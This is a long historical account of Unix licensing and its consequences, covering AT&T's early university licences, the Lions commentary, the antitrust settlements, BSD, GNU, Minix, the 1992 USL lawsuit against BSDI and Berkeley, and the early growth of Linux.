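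Before exchanging code, sites had to make sure they were not leaking a trade secret. According to Cole, each university usually photocopied the signature page of its licence and sent it to the others. Carnegie Mellon kept a file of pages from MIT, Berkeley, Harvard and Purdue, and once it had a site's page, the two exchanged code freely. This custom may have gone further than the contract allowed, because the Nijmegen licence, as Ritchie describes it, permitted disclosure only to the university's own employees and students. However, a site that already had AT&T's source code learned few of AT&T's secrets from another site's copy.

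Sites used the newsletter to advertise software they had written. In the March 1976 issue, excerpted in USENIX's *UNIX News* (2015), Johns Hopkins University offered a BASIC system it had adapted for Unix. That April, Lew Law of Harvard offered to copy and distribute the Unix manuals, and soon afterwards Mike O'Brien at the University of Illinois at Chicago Circle sent out the first tape of users' software. His second tape, announced in November 1976, carried programs from the Rand Corporation, the Naval Postgraduate School, Yale and two other universities. By 1977 users had built for themselves much of what a manufacturer would normally provide.

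They also gained some power over DEC. Unix used the hardware in ways that DEC's own software did not, and often exposed faults that DEC's tests missed. A DEC engineer could dismiss a complaint from one university running an unusual operating system. According to Cole, DEC was more likely to listen when MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and AT&T all reported the same problem.

#### The tape of fifty fixes

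The limits of AT&T's policy became clear when Thompson wanted to correct the Sixth Edition. He had collected about fifty changes, and Katz suspected that people outside Bell Labs had written many of them. The participants have given several different accounts of how the changes got out.

- Thompson told Salus that he was driving to Berkeley to teach for a year and stopped at the University of Illinois to see Greg Chesson, a graduate student whom he hoped to recruit. He left a tape of the changes there and said he "wouldn't mind it if it got around". He thought he might have given it to others too, perhaps Katz.
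- Katz said that Thompson had tried to send out the fixes officially, but that the lawyers "kept stalling". Then somebody "found" a tape on Mountain Avenue, the street where Bell Labs stood. In 1994 Katz admitted that he was the finder, after a phone message had told him to drive there at about two o'clock.
- Cole knows only that the changes reached several sites over the ARPANET, including Carnegie Mellon.

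These accounts are compatible, since more than one copy could have left the building. O'Brien also left written evidence at the time, telling readers of *UNIX News* in November 1976 that he had a listing of all Bell's changes, had itemised about fifty of them and had sent the list to Thompson to check.

Katz recalled that when the lawyers found out, they telephoned every licensee, tried to learn where the tape had come from and threatened "dire consequences" for anyone who did not destroy it. Kelty thinks the lawyers had a real difficulty, because they wanted one licence to cover one definite piece of software, and a tape of repairs by outsiders made it unclear what AT&T owned. A correction from Bell Labs would also have looked like support. AT&T's users therefore had to get improvements from each other, even when the system's author wanted to supply them.

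Cole and Salus both conclude that refusing support forced the users to cooperate. That is plausible, but both men were close to the group they describe (Salus later ran USENIX), and AT&T distributed no similar system with support to compare it with. The source code was probably just as important, because without it users could not have repaired anything. It also let them move Unix beyond DEC's machines. In 1977 Richard Miller and his colleagues at Wollongong in Australia were moving it to an Interdata computer, at about the same time as Ritchie and Steve Johnson did so at Bell Labs.

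### How many sites had Unix

No complete register of licences has been found, and Archibald reports that Bell Labs did not track when it issued them. The best figures come from documents of the time. *Early Unix Growth* (Losh, 2022) takes its early figures from the Unix manuals. In a special issue of the *Bell System Technical Journal*, *UNIX Time-Sharing System* (McIlroy, Pinson and Tague, 1978) reports over 300 systems inside the Bell System and "even more" under licence to outsiders.

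| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 1972 | 10 | Installations, all at AT&T |
| February 1973 | 16 | Installations |
| November 1973 | over 20 | Installations |
| May 1974 | nearly 36 | Requests for a copy since the October 1973 talk |
| July 1975 | 32 | Outside organisations on the *UNIX News* mailing list |
| Sixth Edition, from 1975 | 50–100 | Licences, by Cole's estimate from memory |
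| March 1978 | over 300 | Systems under licence outside the Bell System |

Thompson and Ritchie gave a total of over 600 installations since 1971, in a passage that Living Internet quotes from the same journal issue. This agrees with the count by McIlroy and colleagues. The figure for July 1975 is too low as a count of licensees, because the newsletter's list appears to be Thompson's list of correspondents, cut down to those who had subscribed (Archibald, 2026, *List of earliest UNIX licensees?*). If Cole's estimate is used instead, the number of systems outside Bell grew at least threefold by early 1978. Losh found no counts for 1976 or 1977, and the figures do not show how many of the outside systems were at universities.

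Universities that licensed Unix did not always use it. The University of Utah received a tape of the Fourth Edition and considered it for its new graphics laboratory, but chose DEC's operating system.

The 1975 list also shows how varied the early users were. Besides large universities, it included the research company Rand, the Children's Museum, a high school in East Brunswick, New Jersey, and the Spence School, a private school for girls. It listed five universities in Canada and one each in Scotland, Belgium and Israel. By the end of the decade, Unix had reached Australia, Japan, Austria and the Netherlands.

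### John Lions's commentary

John Lions, who taught computer science at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, read the 1974 paper when the university was about to receive a PDP-11. The university negotiated a licence with Western Electric, and Lions decided to teach operating systems from Unix. Most courses used a toy system because manufacturers kept the real ones secret and the machines that ran them were too busy for students to use. Unix was a real system small enough for a class to read in a term or two, but it had no textbook.

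In 1976 John Lions of the University of New South Wales wrote a commentary on the Sixth Edition's kernel, the central part of Unix that controls the machine. He printed it along with the kernel's source code, which ran to about 9,000 lines. Western Electric gave him permission to print both for teaching. The university bound the code in red covers and the commentary in orange. *UNIX News* announced the pair in March 1977 at 17.70 Australian dollars, including airmail, for licensees only. It also reported that Ken Thompson thought it "a good job".

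Ritchie believed that the early academic licence allowed Lions to teach his course and prepare the commentary, because it let students see the code. Selling the books to other universities seems to have worried AT&T more. Soon after the announcement, a British users' newsletter told readers to order from Bell Laboratories instead. Bell Labs reproduced the work in a single black volume, and by 1978 Lions's own books were no longer available.

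People photocopied John Lions's commentary on the Unix source code. Kelty quotes Peter Reintjes, who remembered getting what looked like a fifth-generation copy. One of his friends spent all night making a sixth, despite the warning on the first page. Cole and Salus still have their own blurred copies. Nobody knows how many were made. Kelty describes several generations of students and programmers who learned how an operating system works from these copies, though they knew from the cover that AT&T did not want them to.

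The copies, now spread around the world, also threatened AT&T's claim that the Unix source code was a trade secret. AT&T responded in 1979 with a stricter licence for the Seventh Edition, which barred universities from studying the source code in their courses. According to Andrew Tanenbaum, who had been teaching from Unix and Lions's book in Amsterdam, many universities then dropped Unix and taught only theory. Tanenbaum decided to write a system of his own that his students could read.

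## AT&T becomes free to sell Unix, and others write replacements, 1979 to 1987

Al Arms of AT&T's patent licensing office announced the terms for the Seventh Edition at the USENIX meeting in Toronto in June 1979. Fees rose, and according to Salus the academic licence "no longer automatically permitted classroom use", so a university may still have been able to ask for permission. Other accounts describe an outright ban, including Tanenbaum's 1987 textbook, which attributes it to AT&T's worry about its trade secret. Ritchie gave *Salon* much the same reason, in a passage reprinted by Linux Today. The article adds that the Seventh Edition and later licences "explicitly prohibited the kind of teaching that Lions had been doing".

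None of these accounts quotes the clause. Collectors have published academic licences from 1973 to 1977 and from 1983, but apparently none for the Seventh Edition, so it is hard to say whether a professor could have negotiated an exception.

It is also unclear how much teaching stopped, because Tanenbaum did not count the universities that he said had dropped Unix. Some university lawyers restricted Unix without being prompted by AT&T. Doug McIlroy, who had managed the Unix researchers at Bell Labs, recalled that MIT's lawyers once banned Unix there entirely because they thought a university could not protect the secret. Replying to him in *System Economics*, Cole (2017) was surprised, since he remembered Unix as common at MIT, and asked when this had happened. The new terms came with the Seventh Edition, so a university could presumably have kept teaching from the Sixth on aging computers.

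### How the sales bar came off

AT&T was now guarding Unix as a valuable product, but the 1956 judgment still kept the company out of the computer business. That restriction was loosened in stages, first by the FCC.

By the 1970s telephone lines carried computer data as well as voices, and the terminals at each end could do some computing themselves, so the FCC could no longer say clearly where telephone service stopped and data processing began. It held two long inquiries, and in the second, Computer Inquiry II, it set a new boundary. AT&T would go on providing "basic service", which meant carrying the signal, at published, regulated prices. "Enhanced services", which add computer processing to the signal, and the equipment on the customer's premises would be sold on the open market, where AT&T could compete only through a separate subsidiary.

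According to Biunno, the FCC made the separation strict. The subsidiary needed its own officers, staff and marketing, and it could not own transmission lines or share computers with AT&T's carriers. AT&T could not advertise the subsidiary's products. The subsidiary also had to "develop or acquire its own software", so if it wanted Unix, it would presumably have had to license it much as an outside company did. The FCC did not impose these conditions on any other telephone company.

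On 3 September 1981 Biunno ruled that the 1956 judgment did not prevent this plan. His main reason was that charges could be "subject to public regulation" without a published tariff. This reasoning affected more than telephones and terminals, because the judgment allowed AT&T to provide whatever counted as regulated communications, and the FCC decided what that was. Biunno held that an antitrust decree could not limit the FCC's mandate. The FCC could therefore change what AT&T was barred from selling by changing its own policy, without anyone amending the decree. When competitors protested that AT&T's size would overwhelm them, he replied that their complaint belonged in the separate court review of the FCC's order. AT&T set up the subsidiary, American Bell, in June 1982.

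### The settlement of 1982 and the break-up

AT&T's larger problem was the 1974 antitrust suit, which had gone to trial before Judge Greene in January 1981. The government wanted to separate Western Electric and the local telephone companies from AT&T. Eight days after Biunno's ruling, Greene refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed violations over a long period.

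According to the Federal Judicial Center, AT&T's managers now expected to lose, and they most wanted to keep Western Electric and Bell Labs. The local companies were less attractive because their profits depended on subsidies from long-distance calls, which competition was reducing. The managers also wanted to escape the 1956 judgment, which kept AT&T out of the computer market, where IBM and Xerox were making large profits. William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division, wanted the local monopolies separated from AT&T's other businesses. He dropped the government's long-running case against IBM on 8 January 1982, the day he announced the AT&T settlement. According to a note in History of Computer Communications, he thought AT&T's entry into computers would give IBM some competition.

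The parties tried to file the agreement in New Jersey as a modification of the 1956 judgment, which would have avoided a public review. Biunno approved it within three days. Greene called the parties' reasoning "disingenuous" at best, took over the New Jersey case, invited comments and received more than six hundred. He approved an amended version on 24 August 1982. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) vacated the 1956 judgment "in its entirety", so the sales bar ended that day, sixteen months before the break-up.

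AT&T gave up its twenty-two local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. It kept the long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and it could now sell computers and software to anyone. The one remaining restriction barred it from publishing information electronically over its own lines for seven years, because Greene feared that it would obstruct rival publishers and come to dominate the news.

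Gilroy (1984), in *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture*, a report for Congress, writes that the old Bell System had assets of $150 billion and almost a million employees in 1983, while the new AT&T expected to have $34.3 billion in assets and 373,000 employees in 1984. AT&T therefore gave up more than three-quarters of its assets, but most of the press called the deal a victory for the company. Frederic Withington of the consultancy Arthur D. Little thought that AT&T had appeared to give away the store but had "really gained the store". The regional companies, however, did well on their own.

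Greene explained that the main justification for barring AT&T from selling computers had been its control of the local telephone companies, which could have let it subsidise its computers out of telephone bills or obstruct rivals who needed its lines. Without the local companies it could do neither to any great extent, so the old restrictions could go. Hardly anyone objected to AT&T selling computers.

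He let the duty to license lapse for a related reason. Telephone subscribers had provided most of Bell Labs' money through the operating companies, so it had "made sense" to require AT&T to share the results. After the break-up AT&T would pay for its own research, and had the duty continued, it would have been the only company in the industry required to license its patents to every competitor, including foreign ones. Both halves of the 1956 bargain therefore depended on the local monopoly and ended when AT&T gave it up.

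The one careful estimate of what followed comes from Watzinger and Schnitzer, who compared patent counts before and after 1984 and found a 19 per cent rise in telecommunications patenting. But the settlement opened the equipment market, let AT&T into computers and ended compulsory licensing at almost the same time, so the estimate combines the effects of all three. The economists attribute the rise to the end of Bell's exclusionary practices, which is plausible because companies outside the old Bell System account for it. Patent counts are again a poor measure of changes in software, where the most visible change was in how AT&T treated Unix.

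### From research project to product

AT&T was already charging companies for Unix before the settlement. Otis Wilson, who managed its software sales, recalled in *The Business Evolution of the Unix System* that the first commercial requests came in 1974, when AT&T had not set a price. Some managers wanted a price high enough to discourage buyers, with a few licences covering the costs. Others, including the developers, wanted a low price to encourage experimentation. AT&T decided to base the price on the market, which Wilson considered the first sign of a real business interest in the software.

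AT&T went further in late 1980, when Western Electric took over funding Unix development and sending out tapes. The federal government was AT&T's largest outside customer, and Western Electric set up a support organisation for government licensees. Wilson does not mention the legal position, but the 1956 judgment exempted work for the government, so AT&T could support these users with little risk. The result was System III, which combined features from earlier versions and reached outsiders at about the same time as the Bell companies. Buyers outside the government still got the software "as is".

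After the settlement AT&T dropped that policy. In January 1983 it released System V with training and technical support and promised to build its future software on it. (Wilson dates the release to a few weeks after the settlement was announced, but it came a full year later.) A new sales organisation inherited more than two hundred unfilled requests, cleared nearly all of them in six months and cut the time to process an agreement from four weeks to one. The lawyers' slowness had made Unix hard to get, whatever the price.

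The commercial prices before the settlement come from a folder of sales material from about 1981. *Some AT&T Promotional Material/Pricing from Early 80s* (segaloco, 2023) is a transcription of that folder for the Unix Heritage Society. It lacks some headings, but the manual listed with each price shows which version the price is for. *AT&T prices for Unix v7 in 1981* (Gromnitsky, 2023) also lists $28,000 for the Seventh Edition. University prices for 1983 and 1984 come from lists that Ritchie described on his Bell Labs page, and the 1992 prices come from a news report, *AT&T Unit Sues UC Berkeley*.

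| Date | Licensee | Version | First computer | Each further computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1981 | Company | Sixth Edition | $20,000 | $6,700 |
| About 1981 | Company | Seventh Edition | $28,000 | $9,400 |
| About 1981 | Company | 32V, for DEC's larger VAX | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| About 1981 | Company | System III | $43,000 | $16,000 |
| September 1983 | University | Seventh Edition, 32V, System III or System V | $400 | No charge listed |
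| February 1984 | University | System V, Release 2 | $800 | Extra charge |
| February 1984 | University, for administration | System V, Release 2 | $16,000 | Not known |
| 1992 | University researchers | Current version | $5,000 | Not known |
| 1992 | Company | Current version | Up to $100,000 | Not known |

A company's licence covered one particular machine, and according to Gromnitsky, the buyer had to give AT&T the computer's model, serial number and location. Companies that already had an older version paid less to upgrade to System III. The upgrade cost $26,000 from the Sixth Edition, $18,000 from the Seventh and $6,000 from 32V. Including the earlier licence, an existing customer paid $46,000 in total in each case, $3,000 more than a new customer.

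Universities paid much less for Unix than companies did. In June 1984 Hall, a user at the Rand Corporation, recalled in *News article on AT&T* (1984) that for many years a single $300 fee had covered any number of computers at one institution. California's state colleges licensed 27 machines that way, at about $11 each, though fewer than half ever ran Unix. In the early 1980s a company paid about a hundred times as much as a university. By 1992 it paid at most twenty times as much, because the university price had risen faster.

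AT&T kept its cheap academic licence after the end of the judgment that people usually credit for it. In January 1985, Gwyn (1985) wrote in *AT&T and Unix* that the educational licence existed partly for historical reasons, since AT&T had once been unable to market software. He thought the company now also saw the discount as being in its long-term interest, but he did not claim to know why. AT&T still charged universities $800 in 1984, when it was free to set any price, which suggests that the legal limits were never the only reason for the low price.

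Companies cared more about the right to resell Unix than about the fee. Commercial users had long asked to sublicense it, and the System III terms let a manufacturer ship it to its own customers in machine-readable form after a non-refundable payment of $25,000. According to Salus, at least two dozen firms sold systems derived from System III or System V during the 1980s, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Microsoft. These firms now depended on AT&T, which was also their competitor. In late 1987 AT&T announced that it had bought a large stake in the workstation maker Sun Microsystems and would give Sun preferential treatment as it developed new software. This alarmed the other manufacturers, and in May 1988 DEC, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and four European and American partners formed the Open Software Foundation to produce a Unix that would eventually need no licence from AT&T.

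### Stallman's GNU project

In September 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, announced on computer newsgroups that he would write a complete system compatible with Unix and give it away, so that people could do without AT&T's licence. He called it GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix". His reason was moral. He wrote that the golden rule required that "if I like a program I must share it" with other people who liked it, and that he could not "in good conscience" sign a non-disclosure agreement or a software licence agreement.

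That ruled out AT&T's licence, which forbade its holders to pass on the source code, and nearly every other commercial licence too. Salus traces GNU to a quarrel involving Symbolics rather than AT&T. Symbolics was one of two companies that grew out of the laboratory's project to build computers for the programming language Lisp. It hired many of the laboratory's programmers and came to keep its improvements for its own customers, and the group that had shared code with Stallman fell apart.

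AT&T had more influence on what Stallman chose to write. In the *GNU Manifesto* of 1985 he called Unix "not my ideal system" but "not too bad", and argued that a compatible system would be convenient for many other people to adopt. It was convenient because so many of them already used Unix, partly as a result of AT&T's wide licensing. Unix was also a collection of fairly small programs, so volunteers could replace it piece by piece and test each new part on an existing Unix machine. They had to write the parts afresh because of AT&T's secrecy.

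Stallman then had to stop somebody else from doing to GNU what Symbolics had done to the laboratory's software. If he had simply given up his rights, a company could have taken the code, improved it and sold the result under a secrecy agreement. So he kept the copyright and used it to set conditions. In 1985 he released GNU Emacs, a text editor, under a licence that worked like this:

- Anyone could copy the program, study it, change it and sell it.
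- Anyone who distributed a copy, changed or not, had to make the source code available.
- A changed version had to go out under the same licence, so the next recipient got the same rights.

A distributor who rejected Stallman's conditions had no permission to copy the code. This method relied on copyright in programs, which Congress had clarified only in 1980. AT&T's licence also bound everyone who received the code, but it confined the code to the licensed site, while Stallman's prevented anyone from making it proprietary.

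The conditions had practical effects fairly early. A biography of Stallman published by O'Reilly describes how John Gilmore, a consultant to Sun, adapted Emacs to the company's version of Unix and published his changes because the licence required it. Gilmore did not resent this and thought the licence put into words what programmers already believed about sharing, at a time when most such notices were "very informal". In 1989 Stallman combined the terms he had used for separate programs into one General Public License. By the end of 1987 GNU had an editor and a C compiler that many Unix users preferred to the commercial ones, but it still had no kernel, so nobody could run a computer on GNU alone.

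### Tanenbaum's Minix

Minix, which Tanenbaum published in 1987, did have a kernel. AT&T's terms were the direct cause of its creation. When Salus asked Tanenbaum why he wrote it, he answered, "It was the new licensing restrictions." His textbook gives the same explanation. It is better evidence than most of the recollections about Unix licensing because it came out only eight years after the change, though it is still one teacher's account of his own motives. Greg Rose, a former student of Lions, saw Minix as part of a pattern and told Salus that AT&T's attempts to stifle something had often "caused the opposite to happen".

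Tanenbaum avoided the licence by writing all of Minix himself. It behaved like the Seventh Edition for users and offered programs the same basic services, but he organised the code differently. Copyright law did not require permission for an independent rewrite. Trade secrecy was less simple, because he had read AT&T's source code at a university that had presumably promised to protect the code's "methods and concepts". But the main ideas had been in print since 1974, and a textbook on operating systems would have covered most of them.

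AT&T's licence explains why Tanenbaum wanted a replacement for Unix, but the restriction had been in place since the Seventh Edition, eight years before Minix. Cheaper computers probably explain the timing. The Unix machines of the 1970s had cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a class had to share one. Tanenbaum wrote Minix for the Intel processors in the IBM personal computer, which went on sale in 1981, and a new teaching system was much more useful once students could afford a computer to run it on. The lower price probably also explains why so many people outside universities took up Minix.

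Readers could study Minix, since the book printed much of its source code, but it was not free in Stallman's sense. The publisher held the copyright and sold the disks, and readers who improved the system could not freely distribute their own complete versions. Tanenbaum also turned down many of the additions readers sent him, because he wanted to keep Minix small enough to teach in a term.

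## Berkeley Unix, the 1992 lawsuit and the rise of Linux

Unlike Stallman and Tanenbaum, who wrote their systems from scratch, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, started with AT&T's source code, added to it for more than a decade, and then removed AT&T's part. *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (McKusick, 1999), written by one of those programmers, is the fullest account. It describes the work well but is less reliable on dates.

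Berkeley's first Unix tape arrived in January 1974, a month after its licence took effect. When the system crashed, Thompson debugged it from New Jersey by phoning the machine room and having a student, Keith Standiford, put the handset into a modem. The computer scientists shared the machine with the mathematics and statistics departments, which preferred DEC's software, so Unix ran for only eight hours a day, and the hours changed daily. Students in the operating systems course still chose it over the university's mainframe.

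Thompson taught at Berkeley for a year from autumn 1975. During that year two new graduate students, Bill Joy and Chuck Haley, extended a system he had begun for the programming language Pascal. After he left, they moved on to the kernel, first installing the fifty fixes from the tape that Bell's lawyers had tried to suppress. Other universities asked for the Pascal system, so Joy put it on a tape with a text editor and called the tape the Berkeley Software Distribution (BSD). McKusick dates this to early 1977, but most histories give 1978.

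| Release | Date | Copies, by McKusick's count | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSD | 1977 or 1978 | About 30 | Pascal system, the editor ex |
| 2BSD | Mid-1978 | Nearly 75 | The full-screen editor vi |
| 3BSD | December 1979 | Nearly 100 | Virtual memory for DEC's VAX |
| 4BSD | October 1980 | Nearly 150 | Job control, better mail handling |
| 4.1BSD | June 1981 | About 400 | Faster kernel |
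| 4.2BSD | August 1983 | Over 1,000 site licences in 18 months | Internet networking, faster file system |

The first two tapes were additions to AT&T's system, but 3BSD was a complete operating system. Berkeley had bought a VAX, and AT&T's Unix for that machine, called 32V, could only run programs that fitted into the machine's physical memory, at first one megabyte. Joy and another student, Ozalp Babaoglu, added virtual memory, which keeps the parts of a program that are in use in memory and the rest on disk. All of Berkeley's later VAX releases grew out of 32V, which is why the lawsuit was about that version.

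### DARPA's money and the Internet code

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the ARPANET, needed to replace ageing computers at its research centres. The largest cost was moving the centres' software to new machines. The centres' needs varied too much for DARPA to pick one manufacturer, so it decided to standardise on one operating system. It chose Unix because Unix had already been moved between different computers. Bob Fabry, the professor who had first asked for a copy of Unix, proposed that Berkeley supply an improved 3BSD. DARPA gave him an 18-month contract from April 1980, and he set up the Computer Systems Research Group with Joy in charge of the programming. A second contract, for two years, was worth almost five times as much, and half of the money went to Unix.

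DARPA most needed networking. TCP/IP is the set of rules that computers on the Internet use to divide data into packets, address them and resend any that go missing. Rob Gurwitz of Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the company that built the ARPANET, gave Berkeley an early implementation. Joy fitted it into the kernel and made it faster, and he and Sam Leffler then reorganised the code so that one machine could use several kinds of network at once. AT&T's System V had no networking, so most manufacturers of Unix computers shipped 4.2BSD instead. They usually went back to System V once AT&T had added Berkeley's improvements to it.

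BBN later complained that Berkeley was still using BBN's prototype and asked DARPA to make the group adopt the finished version. DARPA sent both to an outside tester. BBN's code handled congestion better but crashed under stress, while Berkeley's passed every test, and DARPA kept it.

Users still depended on AT&T. Berkeley always shipped the complete source code, including AT&T's files, so every recipient first needed an AT&T source licence. The Regents of the University of California's *License Agreement* (1986), which recipients of 4.3BSD signed, begins by naming AT&T as the owner of 32V. For a university with a cheap academic licence, this was mostly paperwork. Salon (2000) reported Ritchie's view that anyone who wanted to work on the code could usually get access to it somehow. Small companies that wanted to sell something had a harder time.

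### Taking AT&T's code out

Companies that wanted to sell TCP/IP products for personal computers asked Berkeley to release the networking code separately, because AT&T's fees made a cheap product impossible. This was easy because Berkeley and its contributors had developed all the TCP/IP code, and 32V contained none of it. In June 1989 Berkeley published the code as Networking Release 1. Anyone could change it, sell it or build it into a product whose source code they kept secret, as long as they kept the copyright notices and credited the university. Stallman's licence would have required them to share their changes. The tape cost $1,000, and several hundred organisations bought it even though the terms let anyone with a copy pass it on and several large sites soon offered it for free download.

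Keith Bostic, who had joined the group in 1986, then proposed releasing much more of the system. McKusick and Mike Karels told him that if he could replace the hundreds of utilities and the large C library, they would deal with the kernel. They privately expected to hear no more about it. Bostic asked programmers over the network and at USENIX meetings to rewrite the utilities from scratch, using only their published descriptions, and offered only to list their names among the contributors. Within 18 months volunteers had rewritten nearly everything important.

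For the kernel, Bostic, Karels and McKusick went through the distribution file by file and removed the code that came from 32V. They left out six files containing AT&T code that they could not easily replace. Berkeley also asked Unix System Laboratories (USL), the AT&T subsidiary that by then owned Unix, to review the software, and says USL would not cooperate. After much internal debate the university approved the release, and Networking Release 2 (Net2) began shipping in June 1991 on the same terms as the first Networking Release.

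Net2 was a nearly complete operating system, missing only six files. Bill Jolitz wrote them and put the result, 386/BSD, on the network for free. It ran on personal computers with Intel's 386 processor. A new company, Berkeley Software Design (BSDI), built its own version, BSD/386, from Net2 and the same six files, and from January 1992 advertised it for $995 with source code. BSDI described this as 99 per cent off the price of System V, which implies a System V price of about $100,000. The university later put the cost of a licence at about $200,000. BSDI invited customers to call 1-800-ITS-UNIX.

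### The claims against BSDI and the university

USL sued BSDI in the federal court in New Jersey on 20 April 1992. BSDI gave up the telephone number within days, but USL also objected to the code. According to McKusick, BSDI answered that all its code except the six files came from the university, which gave that code to anyone, and the judge told USL to restate its case on the six files or have it dismissed. The docket, *Unix Systems v. Berkeley Software*, lists no such ruling, though the judge may have said something similar informally. In July USL added the university's regents as defendants.

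The amended complaint made eleven claims, some of them about the Unix trademark. Three concerned the code:

- **Copyright.** The university and BSDI had copied and distributed USL's source code.
- **Trade secrets.** Net2 disclosed confidential parts of 32V, and BSDI used them.
- **Contract.** The university had broken its 32V licence by releasing Net2. BSDI had never signed a licence, so this claim did not apply to it.

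USL asked the judge, Dickinson Debevoise, for a preliminary injunction to stop BSDI from distributing its system until the trial. USL had to show that it would probably win and that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Debevoise (1993) refused on 3 March 1993 in *Unix System Laboratories, Inc. v. Berkeley Software Design, Inc*. He also let USL amend its complaint and rejected the university's motion to dismiss the case, although McKusick remembers him throwing out all but two of the claims that day. McKusick was not a neutral observer, as Debevoise named him among BSDI's founders.

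USL's expert, Professor John Carson, spent over 400 hours looking for traces of 32V in Net2. He found matching names, comments or instructions in 80 of about 8,000 files. (McKusick says Net2 had 18,000 files.) Excluding comments and header files, which hold definitions that many programs share, the overlap was 56 of about 231,000 lines in the kernel and 130 of 1.3 million elsewhere, or about one line in 8,000 overall. Both sides agreed that the kind of lines mattered more than the number.

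### Why the judge doubted the copyright

AT&T had sent the source code of 32V to thousands of licensees without a copyright notice. Under the law for works published between 1978 and March 1989, an owner who published without a notice could lose the copyright. The owner could keep it by showing that only a few copies lacked the notice, by showing that somebody else had left it off in breach of a written agreement, or by registering the work within five years of publication and making a reasonable effort to add the missing notices. USL met none of these conditions. It registered 32V only in 1992, fourteen years after AT&T published it.

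USL's remaining argument was that AT&T had never published 32V, because it had supplied only a select group of universities, government agencies and companies it had screened. Debevoise allowed that the universities and agencies might count as a select group, but he did not think the companies did. AT&T had checked what kind of code they wanted, whether they could pay and whether they would look after its property, as anyone leasing out property would. He concluded that USL had not shown that it could probably defend its copyright.

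AT&T's lawyers probably left the copyright notices off on purpose, because a notice would have suggested that AT&T had published code it called a secret. The omission did no harm while every licensee was bound by a confidentiality agreement, but it became a problem once USL had to rely on copyright against a company that had not signed one.

### Trade secrets and the contract

On trade secrets, USL had to show that something in 32V was still secret after programmers had studied it for years. Debevoise ruled out the file names, function names and header files, because anyone could print them from the machine-readable copies that AT&T had distributed without restriction. He also ruled out the comments, because they gave a competitor no advantage. The copied instructions were harder to rule on. Carson named two functions that he thought Berkeley had copied, and the defendants' experts explained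 how they could have written them from public information. Carson found more examples, the experts answered those too, and Debevoise remarked that whichever side had the last word seemed to win.

He took the overall organisation of the code more seriously. Even if every piece of 32V had appeared in textbooks, a programmer building a system from them would face a great deal of work and might fail, while one who downloaded a complete system would succeed at once, so the arrangement of the pieces might still be a secret. But he could not say that USL would probably win, because he had little evidence about how much of the arrangement was already public, and AT&T had apparently never objected to Berkeley's earlier releases.

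The contract claim was against the university alone, so the injunction did not depend on it. The licence still helped the defendants, because in a 1985 version AT&T had disclaimed ownership of any parts of a modified system that contained none of its software. No court ruled on whether the university had broken the licence. In a second opinion in *Unix System Laboratories, Inc. v. Berkeley Software Design, Inc.*, in September 1993, Debevoise dismissed the contract and trade-secret claims against the university because it was an arm of the state of California, which private parties could not sue in federal court under state law. Part of the copyright claim against the university survived, because Congress had removed the states' immunity from copyright suits in November 1990, seven months before Berkeley released Net2.

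By then the university had sued USL in California. Its complaint of June 1993 alleged that perhaps half of the current System V was Berkeley's code and that USL had left out the credit Berkeley's licence required (The Regents of the University of California, 1993). Berkeley had asked for little else in return for the code. *Free For All*, Wayner's history of free software, describes programmers there who felt used because AT&T took their work and behaved as though it owned all of Unix.

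### The settlement of 1994

The case never went to trial. Novell bought USL from AT&T in 1993, and Novell's chief executive, Ray Noorda, had said that he would rather compete in the marketplace than in court. The parties settled early the next year. On 7 February 1994 Debevoise signed an order dismissing all the claims and counterclaims and vacating his refusal of the injunction, so his doubts about the copyright never became a final ruling. Those doubts probably weakened USL's position in the negotiations, given how little it obtained.

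- Berkeley removed three files from Net2 and made minor changes to others.
- Berkeley added USL copyright notices to about seventy files, which people could still copy freely.
- USL agreed to put the university's copyright notice on certain Unix files and to credit its work.
- USL promised not to sue anyone who based a system on Berkeley's next release, 4.4BSD-Lite.

The first two items and the last come from McKusick. The third comes from the joint press release that Demetriou (1994) forwarded in *UCB/USL lawsuit settled*. BSDI also settled and, according to BSDI (1994), agreed to replace its product with one built on 4.4BSD-Lite. The agreement with the university stayed sealed until a contributor to Groklaw, a legal news site, obtained it under California's public records law. Neither side conceded the other's claims, according to *The 1994 BSD Unix Settlement published*.

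Berkeley released 4.4BSD-Lite in June 1994 and a final update a year later, then closed the research group. Several volunteer projects continued developing the system, including NetBSD, which aimed to run on as many kinds of computer as possible, and FreeBSD, which concentrated on the PC.

### Linux

Linus Torvalds, a student at the University of Helsinki, began writing a kernel for his own 386 computer in 1991. He announced it in August on the newsgroup for Minix users, describing it as a hobby, and put the source code online the next month. He worked on a Minix machine but wrote the code himself, so Linux contained nothing from AT&T and did not depend on Net2. Early in 1992 he adopted Stallman's General Public License.

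GNU still lacked a working kernel, so users ran its tools on Linux. Volunteers soon packaged the combination so that people could install it from floppy disks. Two of these distributions, Slackware and Debian, began in 1993 and still exist. Torvalds released Linux 1.0 in March 1994, a month after the lawsuit ended. McKusick estimated that by 1999 about half the utilities packaged with Linux came from BSD, though supporters of GNU would probably dispute that.

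### Whether the lawsuit gave Linux its lead

Bezroukov, in *How AT&T lawsuit helped to launch Linux into mainstream*, argues that the suit artificially weakened Linux's main competitor when timing mattered most. Some of the evidence supports him. In August 1992, Wagner's *USL Lawsuit Targets UC At Berkeley, BSDI* reported fears that the suit would make it impossible for start-ups to offer cheap or free versions of Unix. The university stopped distributing the disputed code during the case. After the settlement, BSDI, NetBSD and FreeBSD had to start again from 4.4BSD-Lite and merge their own work back in, which delayed them further.

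But the court directly restrained BSDI for less time than the lawsuit lasted. When BSDI asked to postpone the injunction hearing, the judge barred it from shipping finished or updated versions, though according to Tech Monitor it could still distribute the current test version. According to the docket, the hearing moved from 14 December 1992 to 22 January 1993, so the bar probably lasted about three months. After Debevoise refused the injunction, BSDI prepared to ship its finished product and claimed hundreds of orders, Tech Monitor reported. It was also too late to recall Net2. Bostic testified that he had heard of tens of thousands of people copying it from a single online archive, and 386/BSD stayed free to download throughout.

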